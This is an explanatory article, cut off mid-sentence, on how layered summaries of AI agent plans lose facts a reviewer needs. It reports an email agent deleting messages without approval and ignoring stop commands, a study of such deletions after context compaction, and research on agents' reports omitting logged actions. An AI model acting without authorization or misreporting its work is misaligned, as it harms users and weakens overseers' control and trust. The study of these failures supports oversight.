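# Hierarchical summaries of AI plans and the details they leave out

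## Long plans, summaries and the decision to approve

A hierarchical summary condenses a plan in layers. The lowest summaries cover small groups of steps, the next ones condense those summaries, and a single passage at the top covers the whole plan. This can help people supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a file editor or a database. An agent can produce a plan in minutes that would take a person a whole morning to read. If that person has only a few minutes to approve the plan before work begins, the obvious solution is to summarize it. One round of summarizing still leaves too much text when the plan is very long, so the summaries have to be summarized too. But someone who approves a plan from its summaries may never learn a fact that would have changed their decision.

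The principal is the person or body that the agent acts for and that approves or rejects its plan. The reviewer is whoever reads the plan or its summary to decide whether to approve it. Often they are the same person, but in a large organization a board may answer for the decision while a manager does most of the reading.

### Why plans outgrow their readers

The agent or agents carrying out a plan need exact instructions, including which files to work on, in what order, and what to do if a step fails. The reviewer needs to know what will happen and what could go wrong, and the detail meant for the agents makes that harder to find.

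The problem grows as people hand over more work and use more agents. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of long-running agents go from making each decision to overseeing execution, while the volume of activity can exceed what they can follow. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025), which presents a prototype interface for supervising groups of agents, cites earlier work on robot swarms in which the effort of directing several groups by hand grows at least in proportion to the number of groups.

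A plan's length matters more because the important steps often don't look important. One example from Sun and colleagues is an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset. The choice may be reasonable, but it can change the population that the analysis describes. In a plan, it would take up one short line and look like routine data cleaning.

### What a reviewer can do

A reviewer can approve a plan, reject it, amend it, or ask for more information before deciding. Existing tools offer roughly these choices. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets the user approve a plan, edit it in a text editor, or keep the agent planning and tell it what to change. The agent cannot edit source files until the user approves the plan, except in an interactive terminal session where the user has made available a mode that skips permission checks. LangChain's software for building agents offers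 similar options for single actions. A person can approve an action, edit it, reject it with feedback, or answer a question the agent has asked.

Amending and asking both depend on the reviewer noticing something. Reviewers can't correct a date they haven't seen, and they have no particular question to ask if nothing seems suspicious. A summary therefore affects all four options, including the ones that seem to protect against a bad summary.

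Approvals also differ in how much they authorize. After approving a plan, a Claude Code user can still check each edit by hand or have a second AI model check later actions. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that needs only one human approval for a whole campaign of experiments. A small panel shows the operator the objective, the method, which sample wells the agent may use and how many injections it may make into the instrument. Once the operator clicks Approve, the agent runs without asking again, and software checks every submission against the approved criteria.

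That panel can be short because it states limits that software enforces, so the operator knows the bounds on all the experiments without needing to know each one. A summary of a plan gives no such guarantee, because it describes only some of what the agent intends to do, and the agent also carries out the parts left out of the summary.

### A hospital moves its records

Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to plan the move of its patient records from an old computer system to a new one. The agent writes 512 steps of 80 words each, or 40,960 words. The reviewer is the hospital's operations director, who has other work that day.

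A summarizing model shortens the plan by condensing each group of eight steps to 80 words. It then condenses those summaries in the same way until one remains. The reading times below assume 200 words a minute.

| Level | Passages | Steps behind each passage | Total words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original steps | 512 | 1 | 40,960 | about 205 minutes |
| First summaries | 64 | 8 | 5,120 | about 26 minutes |
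| Second summaries | 8 | 64 | 640 | about 3 minutes |
| Top summary | 1 | 512 | 80 | 24 seconds |

The whole structure is a summary tree. Its leaves are the original steps, and each summary is the parent of the eight passages it condenses. Moving from a summary to the more detailed passages beneath it is called drill-down. Each round of condensing is fairly mild, reducing eight words to one, but after three rounds the top summary has about one word for every six steps.

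Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used a tree of this kind at OpenAI to summarize whole novels, some of them hundreds of thousands of words long. The first composed summary in each tree typically drew on 10 to 13 summaries of original passages. They point out that a person with access to the tree can trace a relatively isolated fact in a summary back to the original text. This would help someone deciding whether to approve a plan. Wu and colleagues also report that the finished summaries often left out important details. Tracing can't find those details, because it starts from something the reader has already seen.

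Step 93 of the hospital's 512-step plan, part of the data-quality work, gives the data team until day 30 after the switch to reconcile records whose copy in the new system differs from the original. Step 418, part of closing down the old equipment, deletes the old system's backups on day 7.

Each step looks reasonable on its own. A month is a sensible time to allow for careful checking, and a hospital has good reasons not to keep old copies of medical records longer than it needs them. But the plan retires the old servers at the switch, so after that only the backups hold the original records. Checking would continue for 23 days after the backups were deleted, and if the data team found a damaged record in that time, on day 12 for example, it would have no original to repair it from.

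The two steps are also far apart in the tree. Step 93 belongs to the second of the eight second-level summaries and step 418 to the seventh, so only the top summary covers both. Either fact could be dropped in the two earlier rounds of condensing, because it appears among unrelated steps and nothing nearby shows why its date matters.

If the director read all 512 steps, she would see both dates, though perhaps two hours apart. She would still have to connect them, and 512 steps make 130,816 possible pairs. The full text is therefore an imperfect standard for judging the summary, but it does give a careful reader the chance to make the connection.

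### A true summary that misleads

Here is a top summary that the model might produce for the hospital, at exactly 80 words:

> The hospital moves its patient records to the new system over one weekend. Staff rehearse the move twice, and clinics keep paper copies of urgent records during it. Software compares every copied record with the original, and the data team reconciles any that do not match. The IT department trains ward staff, monitors the new system daily and responds to faults around the clock. It also retires the old servers and deletes their backups, which ends the old storage contract.

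If the plan supports every sentence in the summary, the summary is what researchers call faithful. A checker who compared each sentence with the plan would find no error.

It would still mislead the director. She reads that the data team repairs mismatches and, two sentences later, that the IT department deletes the backups. Although no sentence states which happens first, she would naturally assume the repairs do, because they are mentioned first and the two dates are left out.

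The failure here is omission, which means that the summary leaves out a fact that belonged in it for the reader's purpose. The definition mentions purpose because every summary drops most of its source, and not all of that is a fault. This summary does not cover the two deadlines, the model of the new servers or the room where the rehearsals take place. Only the deadlines bear on whether to approve the plan, so only they count as omissions.

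A decision-relevant detail is a fact about the plan that would change the reviewer's decision if she knew it, alone or together with other facts. The hospital case shows why the definition includes combinations of facts. The director would probably approve the plan if she knew only about the day-7 deletion or only about the day-30 deadline. If she knew about both, she would amend the plan slightly to keep the backups until the data team has finished. Estimating what such a detail is worth before anyone has identified it is a separate, hard problem.

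Faithfulness and omission can vary independently. A summary that includes both deadlines but mistakenly gives the deletion as day 70 covers the right facts but is unfaithful about one of them. Checking each sentence of a summary against the source will catch that mistake, but it won't catch missing dates, because the summary has no sentence about them to check. To find those, a reviewer has to go through the source and ask what the summary should have included.

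Which details reach the reviewer depends on their salience, or how much they seem to belong in the summary. Among instructions for closing a server room, the date for deleting old backups has low salience. Mandatory disclosure instead requires that certain kinds of facts reach the reviewer, however unimportant the summarizer considers them. For example, a rule could require the summary to include every permanent deletion and its date.

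### What reached the board of TSB

A real case at a British bank had some of the same features, although people wrote all the documents. In April 2018 TSB, which had about 5.2 million customers, moved from the computer platform of its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group, to a new one built by a subsidiary of its new owner, Sabadell. The move was irreversible. According to the *Final Notice* (2022) in which the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB, the bank's board met on 18 April to consider a 972-page memo dated 14 April. At 250 words a page, the memo would take about 20 hours to read at the hospital director's speed.

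Much of that length carried little information. The memo included statements from the heads of the bank's business functions that their areas were ready. These were identical, except that the IT function's had one extra paragraph about the supplier. The supporting evidence was in a virtual data room.

The new platform ran on two data centres that worked in parallel, so that service could continue if one failed. TSB had planned to test both together under realistic load, but in the weeks before the move it accepted the supplier's proposal to test only one. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the memo on this testing did not explicitly mention the change. The underlying test report mentioned the change in connection with the digital channels, but it arrived on the afternoon before the board met. The customer data arrived intact, but after the move, configuration errors in the two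 data centres led to failed sessions on the mobile app and internet banking.

According to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*, Paul Pester, the chief executive at the time, said that he and the board would never have gone ahead had they known of the shortcuts in testing. This comes close to meeting the definition of a decision-relevant fact given above, but it is a claim made in hindsight by someone who left his post a few months after the failure. The board's account is less definite. TSB (2019) maintained that the evidence before the board "signalled readiness", and disputed parts of the independent review it had commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May.

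TSB's IT function regarded the change in testing as purely technical, and even the detailed test report did not identify it as a risk. A director who read that report would have seen the change mentioned but would have had to work out its importance alone. The regulator also criticized the bank's timetable, its oversight of suppliers and its preparation for incidents, so one missing sentence does not explain the whole failure.

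### Plans and reports

People already commonly supervise AI agents by reading a condensed plan before the work and a condensed report afterwards. Google's Antigravity, a platform for software development with AI agents, provides both. According to Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, the agent prepares an implementation plan and a task list before it writes code, and the user can click Proceed or attach comments to the plan. Afterwards the agent produces a walkthrough, which summarizes what it did to verify the result and may include screenshots or a recording of the browser. When Google (2025) introduced the platform, it called scrolling through an agent's raw tool calls "tedious" and offered these documents as a way to check the agent's logic "at a glance".

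In Google's worked example, the implementation plan is a high-level overview, and the concrete task list comes after it. A user who clicks Proceed at the overview approves it before there is a longer text to check its faithfulness against. The hospital's director is better placed because her 80-word summary has another 40,960 words beneath it, and anyone with the time can compare the two.

Even so, her summary can only be faithful to what the agent wrote. She cannot use it to confirm that the agent will follow the plan, or that the new system will behave as the agent assumed. A reader can check a report of completed work against logs and altered files, but learns of a bad choice only after the agent has made it. Sun and colleagues draw part of their test material from real coding sessions in which users objected to something the agent had done. One of their examples is a cleanup that risks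 deleting saved data the user wanted to keep.

A late discovery may do little harm when the work is reversible. Antigravity, for example, lets the user undo changes after each step. But if the hospital's IT department deleted its backups, the director could not get them back, even if a report written on day 8 described the deletion accurately.

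## How nested summaries are built and where they lose detail

The hospital's summary tree is a simplified form of the one Wu and colleagues used for novels. Their model, a version of GPT-3, could process only 2,048 tokens at once. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. A typical novel has well over 100,000 tokens, so the model had to work through each book in pieces.

### From a novel to one paragraph

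A fixed program first cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, at chapter ends and blank lines where possible. An average book yields about 200 passages, and the model summarizes each in at most 128 tokens.

The program then joins neighbouring summaries in groups, and the same model summarizes each group in at most 192 tokens. About 20 summaries now cover the whole book. The program joins up to eight of these at a time, the model summarizes again, and the process repeats until one summary remains. Most books need three rounds of summarizing after the first, so a fact from the original text reaches the final summary only if the model keeps it in all four rounds. Each round shortens the text by a factor of roughly five to ten, with less shortening near the top. In total, 200 passages of 600 tokens shrink to a final summary of at most 384, which is less than one token for every 300 in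 the book.

A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to follow by itself, so the model also receives its own summaries of earlier parts of the book, taken from the same level of the tree. If they don't all fit, the program drops the oldest first. The model cannot use later parts of the book in a summary because it has not reached them yet.

People trained the model by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two machine-written ones, which they could do without reading whole books. Wu and colleagues found that a person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks took. A reviewer with a long plan hopes to save time in the same way.

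### How the book summaries scored

Wu and colleagues tested the finished model on the 40 most popular books published in 2020, according to the reading site Goodreads. None of the books were in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average its summaries scored well below the human ones.

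Summaries of whole books were also rated lower than any of the individual tasks in the tree. The model could do each task acceptably and still produce a poor summary of the book. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors accumulating from level to level.

A further experiment gives a rough idea of how much the last round alone removes. Wu and colleagues had another model answer questions about books and films using only the summaries, then scored its answers by word overlap with reference answers. The answers scored 18.5 with the top summary and 21.0 with the summaries one level below, which are longer and keep details that the final round cuts.

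In one study, moving only the boundaries between passages produced noticeably different summaries. In a summary of a plan, a deletion date might therefore reach the reviewer or be left out depending on which steps were grouped with it.

GPT-3 is obsolete, so these scores don't show how well a current model summarizes. But some of the losses come from the procedure itself, because even a better model would receive only the text that the tree supplies.

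### Where a fact drops out

Wu and colleagues asked raters to judge each summary only against the text the model had just condensed, which above the first level was a set of summaries. If one of those had left out a character's death, raters couldn't mark down the next summary for omitting it. Training also rewarded each summary separately, so the model got no extra reward for keeping a detail that would turn out to matter two levels higher. The rating guidelines penalized small details as well.

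Suppose the first summary of the hospital's decommissioning steps leaves out the date of the backup deletion. A rater comparing the second summary with the first would find nothing missing. The same would be true at the next level, and the top summary could pass every comparison in the tree without the date.

Wu and colleagues considered letting raters consult the original book when the summaries were contradictory or confusing, and thought it might help with the accumulating errors. They decided against it because their models could process so little text at once and because it would have made the raters' work harder.

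Missing context causes a different kind of error. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". This was a reasonable reading of the passage alone, but it seriously misrepresents the book. Summaries of plans can go wrong in the same way. If one step of the hospital's plan is "clear the archive", and only a much earlier step mentions that the archive holds the sole copy of some old scans, a summary of the later step might describe it as tidying up.

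Supplying earlier summaries as context helps only if they kept the explanation of why a detail matters, so it can't help when that explanation comes later. Wu and colleagues give the example of a mystery novel, in which an early detail may seem trivial until the ending shows its importance. By then the model has already summarized the early chapter. Similarly, the model summarizes the 30-day deadline in step 93 of the hospital's plan long before it reaches the backup deletion in step 418.

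A fact can also be spread across so many passages that no single one contains enough of it to keep. Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which small details imply growing love or resentment between characters. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the final summary may miss one of the book's main themes. Suppose that 40 steps in the hospital's plan each take one nurse away from a ward for two hours during the move. Two hours of one nurse's time would probably be too minor to mention in a summary of eight steps. Together, the 40 steps remove 80 hours of nursing from the wards in one weekend, but the plan never states that total.

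Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn where to divide a text instead of relying on a fixed program, which might keep related passages together more often. They doubt that this would solve everything. It seems unlikely to solve the problem for thinly spread facts, because putting 40 scattered steps in one group would separate them from the steps around them.

### The chance of reaching the top

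Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly these losses add up. In a plain summary tree, the model writing each summary has only the level below, so a fact that drops out at one level can't normally return at the next. To reach the top of the hospital's tree, it has to survive three times:

chance of reaching the top = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

Here *p*₁ is the chance that the first summary includes the fact, *p*₂ is the chance that the second includes it if the first did, and *p*₃ is the chance that the top summary includes it if the second did. If all three are equal, the results are as follows.

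| Chance of surviving each round | After two rounds | After three rounds | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.06 |

If a summarizer keeps a fact nine times out of ten, the director would miss that fact more than a quarter of the time after three rounds. To give it a 95% chance of reaching her, each round would have to keep it about 98.3% of the time. The director needs both deadlines, and if each has a 73% chance of reaching her and they survive independently, she gets both only about 53% of the time.

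A survival chance of 0.9 per round is far too high for an average fact. Suppose each of the 512 steps contains one fact and the 80-word summary at the top has room for ten. Then only about 2% of the facts can reach the top, which corresponds to an average survival chance of about 0.27 per round. A figure like 0.9 makes sense only for facts that the summarizer already treats as important.

Using the same chance at every level also assumes that surviving one round doesn't change a fact's chance of surviving the next. That assumption is unrealistic, and surviving a round could either raise or lower the chance.

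A fact that survives the first round is probably one that the model tends to keep, and the same model usually makes the later cuts. Suppose half the facts in a plan look important and survive each round with a probability of 0.9, while the other half look routine and survive with a probability of 0.1. After three rounds, 36.5% of the facts reach the top, rather than the 12.5% that the first-round average of 0.5 would suggest. Most of the important-looking facts get through, but only one in a thousand routine-looking facts does. The backup deletion date looks routine, so the higher average would not help the director.

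Later rounds can instead be more likely to drop a detail, because the summarizer must weigh it against more important items. In the first round, it weighs the deletion date against steps about cables and door passes. At the top, it weighs that date against the date of the whole move. The deletion date's chances of being kept in three successive rounds might be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which gives it a chance of about 0.16 of reaching the top summary.

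Repeating a fact in several parts of a plan can make it more likely to reach the top summary. If a fact had a 12.5% chance of reaching the top from each of four independent branches, at least one copy would survive about 41% of the time. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because the branches meet near the top and one model writes all the summaries.

### A briefing about foam

Organizations lost information in this way long before they had language models. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers assessed whether the foam had caused dangerous damage, and managers concluded that it had not. *Columbia* broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard.

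The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) includes a slide titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" from the engineers' briefing. A manager could easily take this to mean that the engineers had overestimated the damage to the shuttle's protective tiles. But according to Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting information whose analysis the board used, "conservatism" referred to the choice of models for predicting the damage.

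The last line of the slide gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches for the test data. The engineers were using a model calibrated on debris 640 times smaller than their estimate of the piece that hit *Columbia*. Later analysis reduced the ratio to 400, but the piece was still far outside the range of the tests. The slide had only 11 simple sentences, but they were spread across six levels of headings and bullet points, with this comparison at the lowest level.

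The slide included the mismatch. According to The New York Times (2003), Tufte thought a careful reader would have noticed great uncertainty in the research, but that the slide's summary lines were much more optimistic than the Boeing report beneath them. He called the process "double filtering".

The engineers had already cut their briefing to fit the schedule, and it still took 40 minutes. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, it then became a three-minute discussion topic at the mission management team's meeting. Anyone who shortened the slide by following its own order of importance would have kept the reassuring title and cut the size comparison first.

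The board also found that information about earlier foam strikes was lost between flights. Foam had hit another part of a shuttle on a mission in 2002. At the review before the next mission, managers justified flying by restating the conclusions of earlier assessments without the evidence behind them, and they didn't ask again why the foam had come off. At the review before *Columbia*'s flight, they didn't discuss the strike at all.

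The board concluded from this that people abbreviate and simplify information more as it moves up a hierarchy. Key explanations and supporting information drop out between the analysts and senior leaders, and weak warning signs can vanish from memos and presentations. The board thought it easy to understand how a senior manager could read the slide without realizing that it described a threat to life.

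The slide was only part of the failure. Managers had refused the engineers' request for pictures of the wing, and the leader of the mission management meetings hurried towards the conclusion that there was no safety problem. A manager who has already made up their mind may not act on a clearer slide. Still, *Columbia* shows that a summary can include a fact but put it where the next summary is likely to leave it out.

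### Giving the model the whole text

Current models can often summarize a long text without a tree, because the whole text fits in their input. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which can each process a million tokens at once. The longest book in its experiments, *The Count of Monte Cristo*, has about half a million words, or close to 600,000 tokens. At the same number of tokens per word, the hospital's plan would be roughly 50,000 tokens and fit easily.

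Summarizing the whole plan in one pass avoids some of the tree's problems. The model has both step 93 and step 418, along with any explanation of what the archive contains, so it could in principle notice that the dates conflict. But the director still has only a few minutes to read, so the model must shorten the plan just as much, with one cut of 512 to 1 instead of three cuts of 8 to 1. A single round isn't necessarily three times safer, because a detail's chance of surviving such a severe cut may be very low.

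In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested what models keep in their summaries when given a whole book. They used 16 recent novels averaging 101,000 tokens. GPT-4o listed the main themes, supporting ideas and fine details of each tested section of about 4,000 tokens. Six models then received the full novel and wrote summaries in answer to questions about particular sections.

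For questions about meaning and interpretation, the summaries included 76–90% of the main themes, 43–54% of the supporting ideas and 11–27% of the fine details. The pattern was similar for questions about the plot. Recall of fine details was also up to 10 percentage points lower for the middle of the book than for parts near the beginning or end.

Newer models may do better than these figures suggest, since Deng and colleagues tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A good answer to a question also needn't contain every detail in the relevant section. But the questions pointed the models towards particular parts of the book, while a model summarizing a plan for approval gets no such hint about which step the reviewer ought to see. Longer answers didn't contain noticeably more of the listed facts, so allowing more words may not solve the problem.

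Summarizing a document in one pass is not always better than merging summaries in a tree. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, compared the two on court documents and novels of more than 100,000 tokens each. To check merged summaries against the source, they also tried giving the model sentences copied from the original text along with the lower summaries, to use as evidence when it writes the next summary. A more extreme version passes only the copied sentences to the next level.

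Ou and Lapata scored the results by comparing their individual facts with those in summaries written by experts. Unsupported facts and missing facts both lowered the score. The table gives their scores, out of 100, for the larger of two Llama 3.1 models.

| Method | Court documents | Novels |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 41.5 | 35.2 |
| Plain tree of summaries | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| Tree with source sentences added | 49.7 | 45.6 |
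| Tree with source sentences only | 42.7 | 23.5 |

The one-pass method was at a disadvantage because the model could process at most 128,000 tokens, and Ou and Lapata cut off the rest. This removed almost a fifth of the average court record. The average novel was only slightly too long, but it lost its ending. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a model with a larger context window would do better than a tree of summaries.

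Adding source sentences improved the plain tree's summaries on both kinds of text, though only slightly on court documents. Ou and Lapata also checked the claims in summaries of one novel by hand. With source sentences added, 72.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 59.1% for the plain tree. One novel is a very small sample, but the result agrees with the automated scores.

Passing only sentences copied from the source to the next level of summary worked badly, especially for novels. The resulting summaries tended to focus on casual dialogue and scene descriptions. A copied sentence also takes more space than a summary of the same event, which leaves less room for other events. A plan summary made entirely of exact quotations could likewise leave out most of the plan, even if every quotation were accurate.

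Source sentences are more useful for correcting what a summary includes than for restoring what it leaves out. In one version of the method, the program uses the summary as a search query to find supporting passages. If the summary doesn't mention backups, the search is unlikely to find the sentence about deleting them. At higher levels, the program chooses only from sentences that it selected lower down. If both the first summary and the first selection miss day 7, the program can't recover the date at higher levels.

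### Running summaries and the email agent

A third approach, incremental updating, keeps one running summary of the whole text. As *BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes it, the model processes a document in pieces, updating and compressing the summary after each one. The model can then compare a new passage with what it has kept from all the earlier ones. When the model reached the hospital's backup deletion at step 418, its summary might still include the 30-day deadline from step 93.

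But that deadline would first have to survive many updates. If the model read the plan eight steps at a time, there would be 40 updates between the group containing step 93 and the group containing step 418. Even with a 99% chance of surviving each update, the deadline would survive all 40 only about two-thirds of the time. Early facts go through the most updates, so they are the most likely to disappear if every fact has the same chance of surviving each one.

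AI agents manage their working history in a similar way. As a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can process, a program replaces the history with a summary, and the agent continues from there. Developers call this compaction. In a long session it may happen repeatedly, and each later summary condenses the previous one along with the latest work.

In February 2026, compaction may have caused an agent to act against its user's instructions. Summer Yue, director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta according to Fortune (2026), had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting messages anyway and continued after she told it to stop. In a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Yue said that the arrangement had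 worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her original instruction.

That explanation comes from Yue, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also presents the events as her report. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had tried to remove other instructions telling the agent to be proactive but might have missed something, so the loss of her instruction may not have been the only cause. That loss also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later commands to stop.

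Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation under controlled conditions in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent an inbox to review and told it to suggest deletions without acting until the user said so. When the session exceeded 100,000 tokens, a program compacted it. The researchers then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletions.

Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the user's instruction. The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 sessions. It was also lost in 47 sessions where the agent deleted nothing, so a user watching those would have seen no sign of the loss.

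Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13, but not back to zero. In one example, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. Restoring the missing instruction may not be enough when the rest of the summary describes the wrong task.

The problem also occurred outside email. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions of this kind into long chats, coding and tool-use sessions, and research tasks, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Results varied widely, and one model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7% and 98% depending on the conditions. They also tested 126 requirements that people had written in real software projects, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

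Summaries kept a smaller share of the instructions as the original text grew. In one set of sessions, the better methods kept about 90% of the instructions at 10,000 tokens but considerably fewer at 100,000. The summaries stayed roughly the same length, so more material had to fit in the same space. These losses came from a single round of compaction, before any summary was itself summarized.

Yue's instruction went from a person to an agent, whereas a plan summary goes from an agent to a person. In both cases, though, the summarizing program must similarly either keep or omit one short restriction among a large amount of information about the task. When Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract such instructions and attach them to the finished summary, far more of them survived. The share rose to more than 90%, without any change to the model that wrote the summary.

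## What summaries are found to omit and misstate

Medicine provides some of the most direct evidence about what AI summaries leave out, because clinicians can compare a summary with the patient's notes and judge which missing facts matter. In software development, researchers can also compare coding agents' reports on their own work with logs of what the agents did.

### Missing facts in medical summaries

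*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports comments from ten physicians at UC San Diego Health on a tool that summarizes a patient's earlier notes. Of the comments on 147 summaries, 46 concerned missing information, 5 concerned invented or incorrect information, and 71 were positive. One summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of its source notes mentioned it.

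These counts aren't error rates, because the physicians chose what to comment on. They may also understate omissions, which Kahl and colleagues describe as harder to detect than hallucinations (statements that a model makes up).

The tool ran on the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, and could handle only 8,192 tokens, including the summary. It used the same prompt for every department, which Kahl and colleagues think probably contributed to the omissions, since emergency physicians and primary care physicians look for different things in a record. A plan summary has the same problem if a finance director and a head of security both have to rely on it.

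In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had two models summarize the doctor's note from each of 100 random emergency visits. Two emergency medicine residents compared every summary with its note. They counted a statement as an inaccuracy if the note contradicted it, and as a hallucination if the note contained nothing on the point. They counted an omission when the summary left out a fact from the note that they thought it should have included.

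| Share of summaries with | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| At least one hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| At least one omission | 50% | 47% |
| No errors of any kind | 10% | 33% |

GPT-4 made far fewer inaccurate statements than the older model but left out relevant facts almost as often. Its summaries were also shorter, with a median of 235 words compared with about 370, so they had less room for detail. GPT-4 omitted something relevant from nearly half the notes when it cut them from an average of about 800 words to a little under a third of that length. A single round of the hospital's summary tree cuts the text further, to an eighth of its length.

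The hallucination figure would probably be lower in ordinary use, because in 15 cases the model filled a gap left when someone removed identifying details from the note.

Most of the errors would have done little damage. An emergency physician scored each error in the GPT-4 summaries for potential harm, from 0 for none to 7 for death. Omissions averaged 0.67, which is below the score for inconvenience or mild distress. But two omissions scored 4, for potential permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the emergency procedure for a stroke, and another left out the measured pressure inside a patient's eye. The worst error was a hallucination in which the model wrote that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine.

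These scores roughly separate ordinary omissions from decision-relevant ones. Nearly half the summaries omitted something, but the physician thought only two in 100 had an omission that could cause permanent harm. Smaller omissions can still change a decision, so the share of summaries with a decision-relevant omission is probably between those figures.

### Why published rates differ so much

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates. Kahl and colleagues cite an evaluation of 450 clinical notes that found the same lowest rate, 1.47%, and an omission rate of 3.45%.

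A rate that low can be compatible with the 47% that Williams and colleagues found if one study counts single facts or sentences and the other counts whole summaries. Suppose a summary should contain 18 facts, and the model omits each with a probability of 3.45%. About 47% of the summaries would then lack at least one fact. The rate per summary is more useful to someone approving a plan, because one missing fact can make the approval a mistake.

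Rates also depend on who decides what belongs in the summary. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, summarize 25 hospital stays and used software to pick out ten possible omissions for each summary. Two clinicians reviewed the same candidates with the full notes available. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.84. The lists contained no decoys, so the experiment didn't measure how readily the clinicians would have accepted a candidate that didn't matter.

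People leave things out of summaries too, as the *Columbia* briefings showed. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, clinicians rated the AI summary above the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because the AI summaries in those cases didn't omit important information. But *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* reports that when summaries were meant to capture a patient's personal circumstances and values, the human versions did so more accurately and completely.

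### How conclusions lose their limits

Sometimes a summary leaves out only part of a sentence. If that part limited the claim, omitting it misstates the source by making the claim stronger than the original.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for generalized conclusions in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles. They called a conclusion generalized if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They then compared how often such conclusions appeared in the originals and in the summaries.

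One of the originals reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom also took other treatments. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, omitting the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

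Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's contained one. Summaries from the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, although the count for the newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 40. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

Most of the models instructed to avoid inaccuracies produced worse summaries as a result. Overall, the instruction nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion, and Peters and Chin-Yee can only speculate about why. They also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical newsletter. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI summaries.

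Many of these changes are slight. Turning "was associated with" into "is associated with" counts as a generalization, though few readers would act differently because of it. The dulaglutide example is more serious, since a doctor might prescribe the drug to patients unlike those in the trial.

In a plan, the limits are usually conditions. A summary could change "Clinics that ask for them will receive paper copies of urgent records" to "clinics will have paper copies of urgent records", and the hospital's director would believe that every clinic had a fallback. Both sentences are about clinics and paper copies, so a checker would have to compare which clinics each one covers to catch the mistake.

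### Comparing agents' reports with their logs

Coding agents usually end a session with a short account of what they did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined such accounts in 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real developers' work with coding agents. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, single actions such as reading a file or running a command.

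Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared three records from these sessions. The plan is the agent's description of what it would do, either in a task list or in remarks along the way. The log is the software's automatic record of the agent's actions, and the report is the agent's final message to the user. To compare the prose with the log, they sorted everything into six types of action, including reading, writing and running commands.

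They defined omission as the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

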